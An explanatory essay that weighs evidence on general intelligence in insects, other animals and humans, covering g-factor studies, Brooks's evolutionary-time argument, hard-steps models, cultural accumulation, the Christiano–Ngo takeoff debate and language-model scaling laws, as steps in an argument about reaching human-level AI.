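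The criterion is also easy to meet because there is no agreed way to count tasks. Finding food could count as one task or a hundred. Still, by any reasonable count, a honeybee can do far more tasks than a program that only plays Go.

### Tasks that evolution did not prepare

To meet this criterion, an animal must learn in its lifetime a skill its ancestors had no use for. People, for example, inherit neither the hive-building of bees nor the dam-building of beavers, but they can learn from both.

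The comparison assumes that human skills must have more in common than they seem to. A ship's captain and a blacksmith appear to do different work, but both plan long sequences of small actions and correct their movements as they go. People did not evolve an instinct for sailing or forging iron, yet they are better than other primates at both, and at thousands of other things, so they probably have some ability that all these skills draw on.

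But this compares what a bee inherits with what a person learns. It would be fairer to compare what people learn with what bees learn without an instinct for it. Bees do learn some things this way, but far fewer than people do.

A practised skill is hard to tell from an instinct because it becomes just as fast and automatic. For example, Burkart and colleagues note that chimpanzees from tool-using communities immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't. The researchers therefore look for skills that vary between groups with similar genes. String pulling in bumblebees meets this criterion, since it spread only in colonies that had a trained bee.

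Burkart and colleagues also cite digging wasps as an example of behaviour that only looks intelligent, but the mixed results Keijzer found weaken the example.

If the chicken would do worse at the Rubik's Cube than random turns, it has no ability at that task, so its performance there is a poor example of low-level general intelligence.

But a Rubik's Cube has about 43 billion billion positions, so at one turn a second, random turning would take more than a trillion years on average to solve it. Both chances being compared are practically zero. Most people also fail to solve a cube without instructions, even though they have hands to turn it.

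A fairer test would give the chicken buttons to peck, each turning one face of the Rubik's Cube, and grain whenever it solved the cube. The cube would start one turn from solved, then two, and so on. A chicken that learned the one-turn version but failed at five turns would have a low limit on this kind of task, as one would expect of a weak general intelligence. If it couldn't learn even the one-turn version with patient training, this kind of task would be outside its range. Its ancestors' survival in the jungle gives no reason to expect either result, which is the main weakness of arguing that animals are generally intelligent because they survived.

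Rodents, birds and apes meet this criterion fairly clearly. Laboratory mice learn to tell odours apart, solve several kinds of maze and avoid a shock, and some can work out what an unfamiliar item means by ruling out the items they already know. Pigeons learn to peck at coloured discs according to rules, and captive apes use tools more than wild apes of the same species. Bees meet it only in part, because they usually fail when a necessary step brings no sign of sugar.

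### Transfer between domains

The best test of transfer is to teach an animal to solve a problem in one domain and see whether it applies the solution in another. Experimenters have mostly used an easier test that keeps the task the same and changes the pictures.

In the usual task, an animal must match a sample, as Giurfa's honeybees did, but the two choices are on either side of the sample. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes infant chimpanzees that took 816 trials to reach about 85 per cent correct, then stayed at that level in their first 24 trials with new items. Pigeons seemed much worse, because in early experiments they often failed with new pictures, apparently having memorised each arrangement of the old ones.

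Later experimenters made the pigeon peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, so that it treated the sample as something separate, and trained it on three pictures instead of two. Two pictures can appear in only four arrangements, which a pigeon can memorise, but three can appear in twelve. With both changes, pigeons did as well as monkeys when the test used a new colour and a new shape. Both species failed when the test used two new shapes.

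This result is among the best evidence for a hypothesis that the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed in 1985, that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. He called this the null hypothesis. He argued that when one species does worse than another on a test, the cause may be a contextual variable, such as poor eyesight, weak appetite or a movement that the animal finds awkward, rather than lower intelligence.

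If Macphail were right, a pigeon or a goldfish could also meet any of these criteria that a chimpanzee met through intelligence. But his hypothesis covers only vertebrates, so it doesn't directly support the case for insects.

Most of Macphail's critics were hostile, and one called his hypothesis an "epitaph" for the whole study of comparative cognition. Some objected that without an agreed measure of intelligence, nobody can say whether species are equal or different. A more serious difficulty is that almost no result could refute the hypothesis. Macphail admitted that the list of contextual variables is not finite, so a defender can always suggest another one.

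Some tests are less open to this defence. In reversal learning, an animal first learns that one of two things brings food, and then the experimenter swaps them. Burkart and colleagues point out that animals face the swap only after mastering the first stage, so poor eyesight or lack of interest should already have shown up. In a comparison of 24 groups of primates, reversal learning was the task most closely associated with overall performance, and the groups that did better overall tended to have larger brains. These results are hard to explain if the groups are equally intelligent.

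Colombo and Scarf accept half of Macphail's claim. They see no difference in kind among non-human vertebrates, but they think species differ in how carefully an experimenter must arrange the conditions before an ability appears. That concedes a good deal, because a pupil who can use fractions only when the teacher sets them out in one way understands them less generally than one who can use them anywhere.

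Bees do surprisingly well on the easier kind of transfer, applying matching rules to new patterns and even across senses, from smells to sights. But in each of these experiments the bee was still looking for sugar by the same rule. Nobody seems to have shown that an insect can use something it learned about food to solve a different sort of problem, such as repairing a nest or escaping from an enemy. Burkart and colleagues also noted that no study of rodents or primates had checked whether the individuals that do best across many tests are also the best at transferring solutions between domains.

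### A common ability behind different skills

A person may be good at chess, cooking and carpentry because she has three separate talents or because she has one ability that helps with all three. Researchers usually look for a common ability by testing many individuals on many tasks and checking for a g factor, a statistical sign that those who do well on one task tend to do well on the others.

The strongest evidence of general intelligence outside humans comes from mice. According to Burkart and colleagues, g, the general factor in intelligence, usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the differences between mice across a set of learning tasks, compared with about 40 per cent in people. Drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more but did not make them learn better, so g isn't simply boldness. Training the mice's working memory did raise their g scores. This result matters more than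 the correlations because it shows that changing one ability can improve several skills.

The evidence for other animals is less consistent. Researchers found a g factor in 99 chimpanzees, and the results held when they retested most of the animals two years later. Amici and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, compared 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks and found no general factor. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report a common factor in pigeons, but *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports that correlations in pheasants were weak and some were negative.

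Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive tests. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which means an animal's result on one test accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in another. They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals was relatively weak.

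An average of 0.185 sounds incompatible with a factor that accounts for 35 per cent of the variation, but the two can describe the same data. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the share that the first principal component (the usual stand-in for g) accounts for is

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests have a correlation of 0.185, the first component accounts for 35 per cent of the variance. If the five tests are unrelated, it still accounts for 20 per cent. The pheasants' first component also accounted for 35 per cent, but that figure is misleading because the minimum with four tests is 25 per cent, and one test loaded in the opposite direction from the other three.

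### What a g factor cannot show

Even a strong g factor would not show that a species is generally intelligent, because g describes how individuals differ, not what they can do. In a group of a hundred pocket calculators, for example, those with weak batteries would be slower at addition, division and square roots alike. The group would therefore have a strong g factor, even though every calculator in it can do only arithmetic.

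A sick bee is likely to do badly at everything. In *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) suggest that a single mutation or virus could do widespread damage in an insect's brain because the brain contains relatively few types of cell. They offer this as one possible source of general ability in simple animals, but such damage would produce correlations between skills even if each skill had its own circuit.

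Two 2017 papers criticize Burkart and colleagues. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, so it doesn't justify conclusions about how a mind works. The title of Arden and Zietsch's paper states their objection: *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

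The absence of a g factor proves just as little. If every member of a species had a broad ability to the same degree, that ability would produce no differences between individuals and so no g. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note, test designers drop the questions that everyone gets right, which removes whatever all the subjects have in common. Upbringing can also hide a general ability. If one chimpanzee grows up fishing for termites and another cracking nuts, each will be better at its own task, even if both learned through the same ability.

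Researchers analysed the results of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks and found no single general factor in either group, but nobody concluded that two-year-olds lack general intelligence.

### Whether bees that learn one thing well learn others well

Finke, Scheiner and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*, gave each bee three problems. The bee first learned that one colour or odour brought sugar and another did not. The experimenters then swapped which one brought sugar. In a separate combination task, either of two new signals brought sugar on its own, but the two together brought none. A bee can't solve this by adding up what it knows about each signal, because that would lead it to expect sugar from the pair. Some bees flew freely, and others sat in a harness and stuck out their tongues when they expected sugar.

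| Experiment | Bees | First choice and swap | First choice and combination | Swap and combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flying, colours | 33 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Free-flying, odours | 22 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Harnessed, visual signals | 140 | Not calculated | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Harnessed, odours | 89 | Not calculated | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Bees that learned the first choice well also tended to do well on the other problems. But none of the four correlations between the swap and the combination task was statistically significant, and Finke and colleagues suggest that bees may specialise in one or the other.

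The evidence for specialisation is weak. All four correlations are positive, and their average weighted by number of bees is about 0.19, nearly the same as the average Poirier and colleagues found across animals. The bee correlations may also be underestimates, because these comparisons left out every bee that had failed the first choice, and removing the weakest learners usually lowers a correlation.

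Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues reanalysed the results for the free-flying bees and found a general factor that accounted for 46.8 per cent of the variation in scores with colours and 52.3 per cent with odours. They call it the first potential demonstration of general cognitive ability in an invertebrate and say that replication is crucial. The factor is less general than it sounds because it is based on only three scores, two of which come from successive stages of the same problem. The sample is also small, effectively 29 bees for colours and 21 for odours. With odours, the factor's correlation with the first choice is 0.997, so it measures almost the same thing as performance on the simplest task.

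Different bees took the colour and odour tests, so the reanalysis can't show whether a bee that is good with colours is also good with odours. Earlier experiments found no such link in honeybees, although one on bumblebees found consistent differences between individuals across colour, shape and odour. Appetite could explain some of the positive results, because bees that respond more strongly to sugar learn better when sugar is the reward.

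Brain research provides more direct evidence about a common ability than these correlations do. Finke and colleagues cite experiments showing that honeybees need their mushroom bodies for the swap and the combination task, but not for a simple choice. The two harder problems therefore depend on the same part of the brain, though perhaps on different neurons within it. Burkart and colleagues write that, even in invertebrates, researchers rarely find a specialised behaviour with its own nervous tissue. New functions mostly seem to reuse existing tissue.

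### How insects score

Insects meet the criterion of range if instincts count. They also meet a modest version of the learning criterion, since bees can learn skills that their ancestors never needed. They fail the demanding version, which requires something like the human ability to learn almost any kind of skill without an instinct for it, largely because they struggle with unrewarded steps. Researchers have not tested whether insects can transfer what they learn from one kind of problem to another. They have tested whether a common ability underlies performance on different tasks, but only for a few learning tasks with sugar as the reward.

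Step 3 is therefore true of insects only if general intelligence means handling many kinds of situation and learning some new ones. Rats, pigeons and apes are safer examples because they learn a wider variety of unnatural tasks, and the evidence of a common ability is strongest for mice. All these animals are also well below human level, so the claim that AGI need not be human-level would be only slightly weaker if the bee turned out to be a bad example.

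## How large the step from animal to human intelligence is

Step 5 of the argument is that the rest of the way to human level is mainly engineering and training. It depends on a premise from biology, that human intelligence differs from animal intelligence only in degree. That premise could be false even if rats and pigeons are generally intelligent, because people may have reached their level of intelligence by acquiring something these animals lack.

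### The argument from evolutionary time

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for the premise in "Intelligence without representation", which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. He looked at when the main forms of life appeared. The last column of the table shows how much of the history of life had passed by each of his dates.

| What appeared | Years ago | Share of life's history already over |
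|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 0% |
| Fish | 550 million | 84% |
| Insects | 450 million | 87% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 93% |
| Forerunners of the great apes | 18 million | 99.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 99.9% |

Brooks concluded that reasoning, language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive and breed. So he built robots that behaved like insects and planned to work up to more intelligent ones.

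In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Rodney Brooks wrote that human-level intelligence had precursors all along the human lineage, and that other animals still have many of them. He also warned against copying the brain too closely. Evolution patched brains together from earlier brains, so they probably contain much that is useless, like the leftover structures in the human gut.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), holds a similar view. In 2025 he told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language a small veneer. Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton replied that what people share with animals is more interesting than what distinguishes them. His criticism of language models is also based on this view.

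Some who treat intelligence and generality as independent axes argue that a working artificial mouse would be quite easy to scale up to human intelligence and beyond, because a mouse's brain seems to have much the same design as a person's and is just smaller. The mouse would be like a small language model with the same architecture as a large one. It would also learn by predicting what it was about to sense, so the physical world could keep correcting it even after it knew more than any human teacher.

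These claims start from different animals. Mice and squirrels are mammals and have the same main brain structures as people, while insect brains have evolved separately from ours for more than half a billion years. Evidence that a mammal's brain scales up well would support Sutton's claim but add little support for Brooks's.

### What the dates measure

For most of Brooks's 3.5 billion years, no creature had any nerves. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the origin of nervous systems at less than a billion years ago. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. When insects appeared, only about 20 per cent of the time from 560 million years ago to the present had passed, or 55 per cent if the starting point is a billion years ago.

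Brooks could answer that the earlier time counts too, because nerves were impossible without cells. But an engineer doesn't have to repeat the evolution of cells. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of evolution may have gone into developing the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, while a computer runs on electricity.

Insects are not our ancestors either, but Brooks could use fish instead, and his percentage would fall only from 87 to 84.

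Years are also an odd measure of difficulty, since evolution works by trying out individuals. Counted in individuals, the last step looks even smaller than Brooks thought. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world has about 10¹⁹ insects and had fewer than 10⁷ people before farming. If a generation lasts 20 years, the six million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees contain 300,000 generations, or at most about three trillion individuals. The number of insects alive today is over three million times larger.

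In one respect, his ranking fits what engineers have found hard. Patel observed to Sutton that AI systems can solve difficult mathematics problems, which almost no animal can, yet lack the continual learning that all mammals have. But this also counts against Brooks's plan of starting with the insect, because the developers built systems that can do mathematics without first building one as intelligent as a squirrel.

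### Luck and the history of life

A step that took evolution few trials may have been easy, or it may have happened by great luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In the first, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce something like people. In the second, only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone who can study the question lives on a planet where human-level intelligence evolved, so we can't tell which possibility is true just from the fact that humans evolved.

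Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Heads puts everyone in the first ten rooms, while tails puts only 1 per cent there, so you should be about 99 per cent sure of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

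The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours a smooth evolutionary path to intelligence, because such a path leads to vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that anyone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. They accept that it may seem objectionable to be so confident on the basis of so little biology.

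Under the self-sampling assumption, other lineages are better evidence than our own of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Our ancestors had to acquire whatever human intelligence requires, but nothing guaranteed that other lineages would. Octopuses, crows and elephants separately developed complex learning and tool use from ancestors with very simple nervous systems. *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* adds honeybees, dragonflies and jumping spiders to the list of animals with complex brains or behaviour. Evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's intelligence.

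That is good evidence for the lower part of the path, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that an octopus may behave intelligently using algorithms that nobody could build up to human level. A chess program, similarly, can beat people at chess and be useless as a starting point for anything else. The same may be true of the bee. No other lineage has reached human level, so the upper part of the path has no independent examples.

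### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution suggests we were lucky to evolve at all. Humans appeared after a large part of Earth's habitable period had passed. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, Carter reasoned, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the time it usually takes matched the life of the Sun. He concluded that intelligent life usually needs far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, and that our history included one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available.

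Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that shows why Brooks's method fails if such steps exist. Somebody has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about attempts that open all five in time. In one such attempt, the locks take 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks still take noticeably less time, but the three hard ones take similar times even though their averages range from 1 to 100 hours.

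We can infer almost nothing about how hard a hard step was from the time our ancestors took to make it. A very hard lock has almost the same tiny chance of opening in every minute. If it does open within an hour, it is about equally likely to have opened at any point in the time available for it. This would be true even if the lock normally took a million years to open.

The model does limit how many hard steps there were. If seven had to happen in sequence within 5.5 billion years, and all of them did, the chance that they finished with at least 1.1 billion years to spare is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent. With hundreds of steps, the chance would be practically zero. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

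Unfortunately, a single hard step is enough for step 5. Carter himself suggested that one of the hard steps was a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

The short time since the first apes counts somewhat against this. Suppose only apes could take the step, they had existed for 18 million years when it happened, and Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. A hard step that succeeded would be equally likely to fall at any time in that whole period, so the chance of its falling in the first 18 million years would be under 2 per cent. But if other large-brained animals could have taken the step, the period began much earlier and the calculation doesn't apply.

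Carter found it hard to imagine why intelligent life would have taken so long to evolve if its evolution were easy. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that there was too little oxygen. They estimate that up to 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed before oxygen settled near its present level, about 400 million years ago. People can't live permanently with less than roughly 53 to 59 per cent of that level, and a fire in the open needs about 88 per cent. On this account, the long delay reflects slow changes in the planet rather than the difficulty of evolving a brain.

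That undermines Carter's case for luck. It also undermines Brooks's table, because a billion-year delay caused by a lack of oxygen doesn't show that insects were difficult to evolve. Mills and colleagues present their model as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, without claiming to refute it, and acknowledge that biologists still dispute whether low oxygen held back the first animals.

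They also explain why human-level intelligence might be unique without being improbable. The first species to reach it may have taken over the niche and driven its rivals to extinction. Neanderthals could be one such rival, though researchers debate whether modern humans caused their disappearance. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about the extinction of all other hominids. The absence of a second technological species is therefore only weak evidence that the last step was hard.

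### Creatures without concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh attacks Brooks's conclusion more directly in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), though he grants that much intelligent behaviour needs no thought. He imagines an insect that eats sugar and has slow predators. It has separate mechanisms for feeding, wandering, running away and stopping short of obstacles, and fixed wiring determines which of them overrides the others. As its surroundings change, the insect seems to choose among goals, although it never predicts the effects of its actions.

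Some human activity is like this. If the pieces of a jigsaw fit tightly enough, a person can complete it by looking in the right places, with hardly any reasoning. Brooks thought nearly all human activity was like this, and Kirsh puts the share in question at 97 per cent.

Kirsh objects that a creature without concepts eventually reaches a limit. A creature has a concept, in his sense, when it can find what different situations have in common, treat that as a thing in its own right and combine it with other concepts. A child with the concept of red can think of a red apple and red paint, and can also imagine a red elephant, which she has never seen. Kirsh argues that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become much simpler with them.

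Kirsh thinks that chimpanzees have concepts, that dogs may have the beginnings of them, and that praying mantises have none. If he is right, the biggest break lies between insects and apes, which counts against Brooks's position but leaves open whether apes differ from people only in degree. Kirsh also remarks that newborn babies mostly lack concepts but soon acquire them. This might give engineers some encouragement, because it means that a brain can develop concepts it didn't start with.

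The bees that matched new patterns seem to meet the first half of his definition. They haven't met the second half, because a circuit that only detects novelty can match patterns without having a concept of sameness that could be combined with other concepts. Researchers could train a bee to choose matching pairs and, separately, to choose whatever is above a line, then test whether it can follow both rules together without more training. If it can, Kirsh's limit would seem much less of a barrier for insects.

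Brooks's approach relied on complex behaviour emerging from many simple mechanisms. In *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Jordanous (2020) quotes an acknowledgement that there is "no a priori guarantee" that this will always work. Some biologists also doubt that brains improve just by adding more of the same. According to Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein identify five major changes in what brains can compute, which produced five fundamentally different types of brain. On that account, enlarging a brain of one type would not turn it into another.

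### Bigger brains

The simplest evidence for continuity between animal and human intelligence comes from counting neurons. In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected in a primate brain of its size, so by this measure it is an ordinary primate brain scaled up.

The result gives less support to the idea of scaling up an artificial mouse. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, and a human has about 1,200 times as many. In rodents, larger brains also have larger neurons, and Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with the human number, 86 billion, would weigh about 35 kilograms. Weight is not a problem for software, but the human brain did not evolve by scaling up a mouse brain on the rodent pattern.

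The total number of neurons isn't what matters either. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex.

Human brains are three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and *General intelligence* treats this difference as too small to explain how much more people can learn. This assumes that ability grows roughly in proportion to brain size, and there is no particular reason why it should.

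In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi explain how a difference in degree could become a difference in kind. They argue that human uniqueness comes from a general increase in how much information the brain can process and share among memory, attention and learning. For example, to understand the sentence "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked," a listener has to keep three unfinished clauses in mind. Somebody who could keep only one would not follow it, and might seem to lack grammar when they actually lacked enough memory.

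An experiment by Stephen Ferrigno, Cantlon, Piantadosi and a colleague (2020) supports them. Children aged three to five and adults from the United States and Bolivia learned to put symbols in order and then spontaneously arranged new ones in a nested pattern, like brackets inside brackets. Many linguists had considered this skill uniquely human, but monkeys showed it too, though only after additional training.

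### A difference in kind

The strongest statement of the opposite view is *Darwin's mistake* (2008), by the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one thing being larger than another. But they argue that only people can reason about the roles things play in a relation, regardless of appearance. For example, a person can see that a captain is to a ship as a head teacher is to a school, though a ship doesn't look like a school.

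Tests of "same" and "different" show the distinction. Pigeons and baboons can learn to sort displays of 16 identical pictures from displays of 16 different ones. They do much worse when each display has only two pictures, although most people still see two different pictures as "different". One explanation is that the animals respond to variety, which can be measured as entropy. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4 bits and two different pictures have 1, while identical pictures always have 0. A "different" display therefore becomes more like a "same" one as the number of pictures falls.

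This is good evidence that animals often solve such problems in another way. It is weaker evidence that they can solve them only that way, since pigeons also failed at matching until experimenters improved the training. Penn and his colleagues' hypothesis would be less plausible if an ape, given enough practice, used an analogy between things that look nothing alike. It would gain support if extra memory and training kept improving apes' performance at everything except such analogies.

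In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same wide range of tests to 32 orangutans and to the chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children whose results showed no single general factor. On physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which amount was larger, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and orangutans 59 per cent. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes only 33 to 36 per cent.

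If children simply had more general intelligence than chimpanzees, they should have done better on both the social and the physical tests. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the tests favoured the children, because a human tested both groups and the children had a parent nearby. That may explain some of the gap in the social tests, but it makes the tie in the physical tests more surprising.

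The children's age also matters. At two and a half, they had most of their adult brain size but very little of their education. Adult humans would have far outscored adult chimpanzees on the physical tests too, and much of that gap would have come from what the humans had learned from other people.

### Knowledge that accumulates

That suggests a third explanation of human success, besides bigger brains and a new mechanism. Humans pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with more than the last. Patel put this to Sutton with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. No one person could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic, because it takes a long series of steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely. People copy their elders, occasionally improve the method and pass it on. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning.

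A small difference can still have a large effect. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of teaching lasts on average 1/(1 − p) links, including the one that fails. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, observes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent therefore doubles the chain's average length, from 10 links to 20.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* likens the turning point to the start of an epidemic, when cultural knowledge began to spread faster than it died out. Suppose everyone who can make a fishing net teaches an average of 1.08 other people. If learning is 90 per cent accurate, each net-maker produces 0.97 new ones, and after a hundred generations the number of people with the skill falls to about 6 per cent of what it was. If learning is 95 per cent accurate, each produces 1.03, and the number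 grows 13-fold over the same period. A very small difference between learners' brains can therefore determine whether a group keeps its inventions.

Real skills vary in how hard they are to teach. As a reply to Ngo points out, catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so better copying might add skills one at a time rather than in a sudden jump. The jump is more likely if later skills depend on earlier ones.

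In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope also attributes the sudden part of human progress to culture. He argues that our ancestors' abilities grew smoothly as their brains grew, until accumulated knowledge sped up their progress.

Culture is an awkward explanation for those who think chimpanzees are almost as general as people, so some of them concede that it may have made humans more general. They describe evolution as a slow learning process. Brains added a faster one hundreds of millions of years ago, and culture added a third, perhaps a hundred thousand years ago. The third may have required a certain amount of intelligence before it could work, and there could be further levels that no human has reached.

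Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because an animal raised among humans doesn't develop human intelligence. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never learned to speak, partly because of her vocal tract. But Ngo notes that parrots can form words easily and have not developed even a simple language in the wild.

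Critics argue that if culture alone explains the gap between animal and human intelligence, it is a strange coincidence that humans seem to have gained the ability to reason about almost anything at about the same time as the ability to support culture. Individual scientists also sometimes advance a field much further than equally well-educated colleagues. The simplest explanation is that the abilities to reason and to support culture helped each other. A species with more knowledge to pass on gains more from brains that can absorb it, and those brains then produce more knowledge.

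### What natural selection rewarded

Even if the step from ape to human was abrupt, AI might not repeat it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for the ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. These abilities, which later made humans so powerful, only slightly affect how well a chimpanzee finds fruit, avoids leopards and gets on with other chimpanzees. So it would not be surprising if a few simple changes made chimpanzees far better at science, since natural selection would not have strongly favored those changes.

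People also outperform chimpanzees on the tasks that chimpanzees evolved for, but by a smaller margin. AI developers improve their systems for reasoning and useful work from the start, which natural selection did not do with chimpanzees. Christiano therefore expects that an AI roughly as far along as a chimpanzee would be much more useful than a chimpanzee, and that progress from there to human level would be continuous, though still fast by ordinary standards.

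This supports step 5 by removing one reason to expect a barrier just below human level. It also makes it less plausible that an artificial animal would suddenly become a person, since the system would already have had many of the relevant abilities in a weaker form for some time.

Ngo is not convinced that natural selection simply overlooked culture, and he considers three explanations for why other animals have so little of it. He gives a 40 per cent chance that the main reason is that culture is of little use until an animal's other skills are good enough, and a 15 per cent chance that it is that culture requires complicated mental abilities. He gives 45 per cent to the explanation closest to Christiano's, which is that culture is hard to start. Language is useless to the first animal that has it, because no other animal is listening, and a listener also has to trust the speaker. But altruism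 faced similar obstacles and still evolved, often starting among relatives. If a little culture would have helped chimpanzees as much as Christiano's argument suggests, it is odd that they didn't develop more.

One reply compares evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late in her career because she needs it for relativity. She learns it very fast because she already knows so much mathematics. Her record in algebra would show a sudden jump even though her progress in physics had been steady. The jump wouldn't mean that she had been bad at learning algebra before, since she hadn't been trying.

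Ngo proposes a thought experiment to separate the two views. Suppose people bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would reach one much more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as uneven as our ancestors' was, because some abilities may be of little use until several others are in place.

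He also doubts that AI developers will always select for the right thing, giving only a 30 per cent chance that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. If they neglect one for years while their computers get faster, discovering it later could cause a jump as abrupt as the one from apes to people.

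## Whether reaching human level is mainly engineering and training

Ngo suspects that developers might overlook a simple but powerful improvement for years. If so, the remaining progress to human level may require a new idea as well as a lot of work. Step 5 of the argument gives little weight to this possibility. People interpret that step in at least three ways, and whether it is right depends on the interpretation.

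The claim that reaching human level is mainly engineering and training can mean, at its weakest, that human-level AI is physically possible. Hardly anyone in the field disputes this, because human brains are physical objects that run on about 20 watts. But a drug that cures every cancer may be physically possible too, and that wouldn't make finding it mainly an engineering problem.

A stronger claim is that human-level AI needs no new scientific idea, because combining known methods well would be enough. The strongest claim is that present designs will reach human level through more training and scaling, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), data and computation while keeping the design. The scaling claim implies the other two, but someone can accept that no new idea is needed and still think that today's designs combine known methods in the wrong way.

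The word "engineering" blurs these differences. If it includes inventing new ways for machines to learn, then every conceivable route to human level is engineering and the claim can't be false. A cutoff date would make the claim more precise. If a well-funded, competent team could reach human level using only methods published by the end of 2026, in any combination and at any scale, then no new idea was needed.

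### What scaling does

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that a simple formula fitted their losses well:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that no amount of scaling would remove, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Other researchers have since got somewhat different constants from the same data, but the curve has the same shape. The computation needed for training grows with N times D, so each row of the table below takes a hundred times as much computation as the one before.

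| Parameters | Tokens | Computation | Loss | Loss above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 | 0.22 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the error that scaling can remove. This is the best evidence for the stronger versions of step 5, because a company can roughly predict the improvement before paying for it and needs no new ideas to achieve it. A lower loss also tends to bring abilities that nobody trained for separately. For example, a model that can add will predict the number after an equals sign better than one that can't, so enough training to predict text pushes a model towards learning addition.

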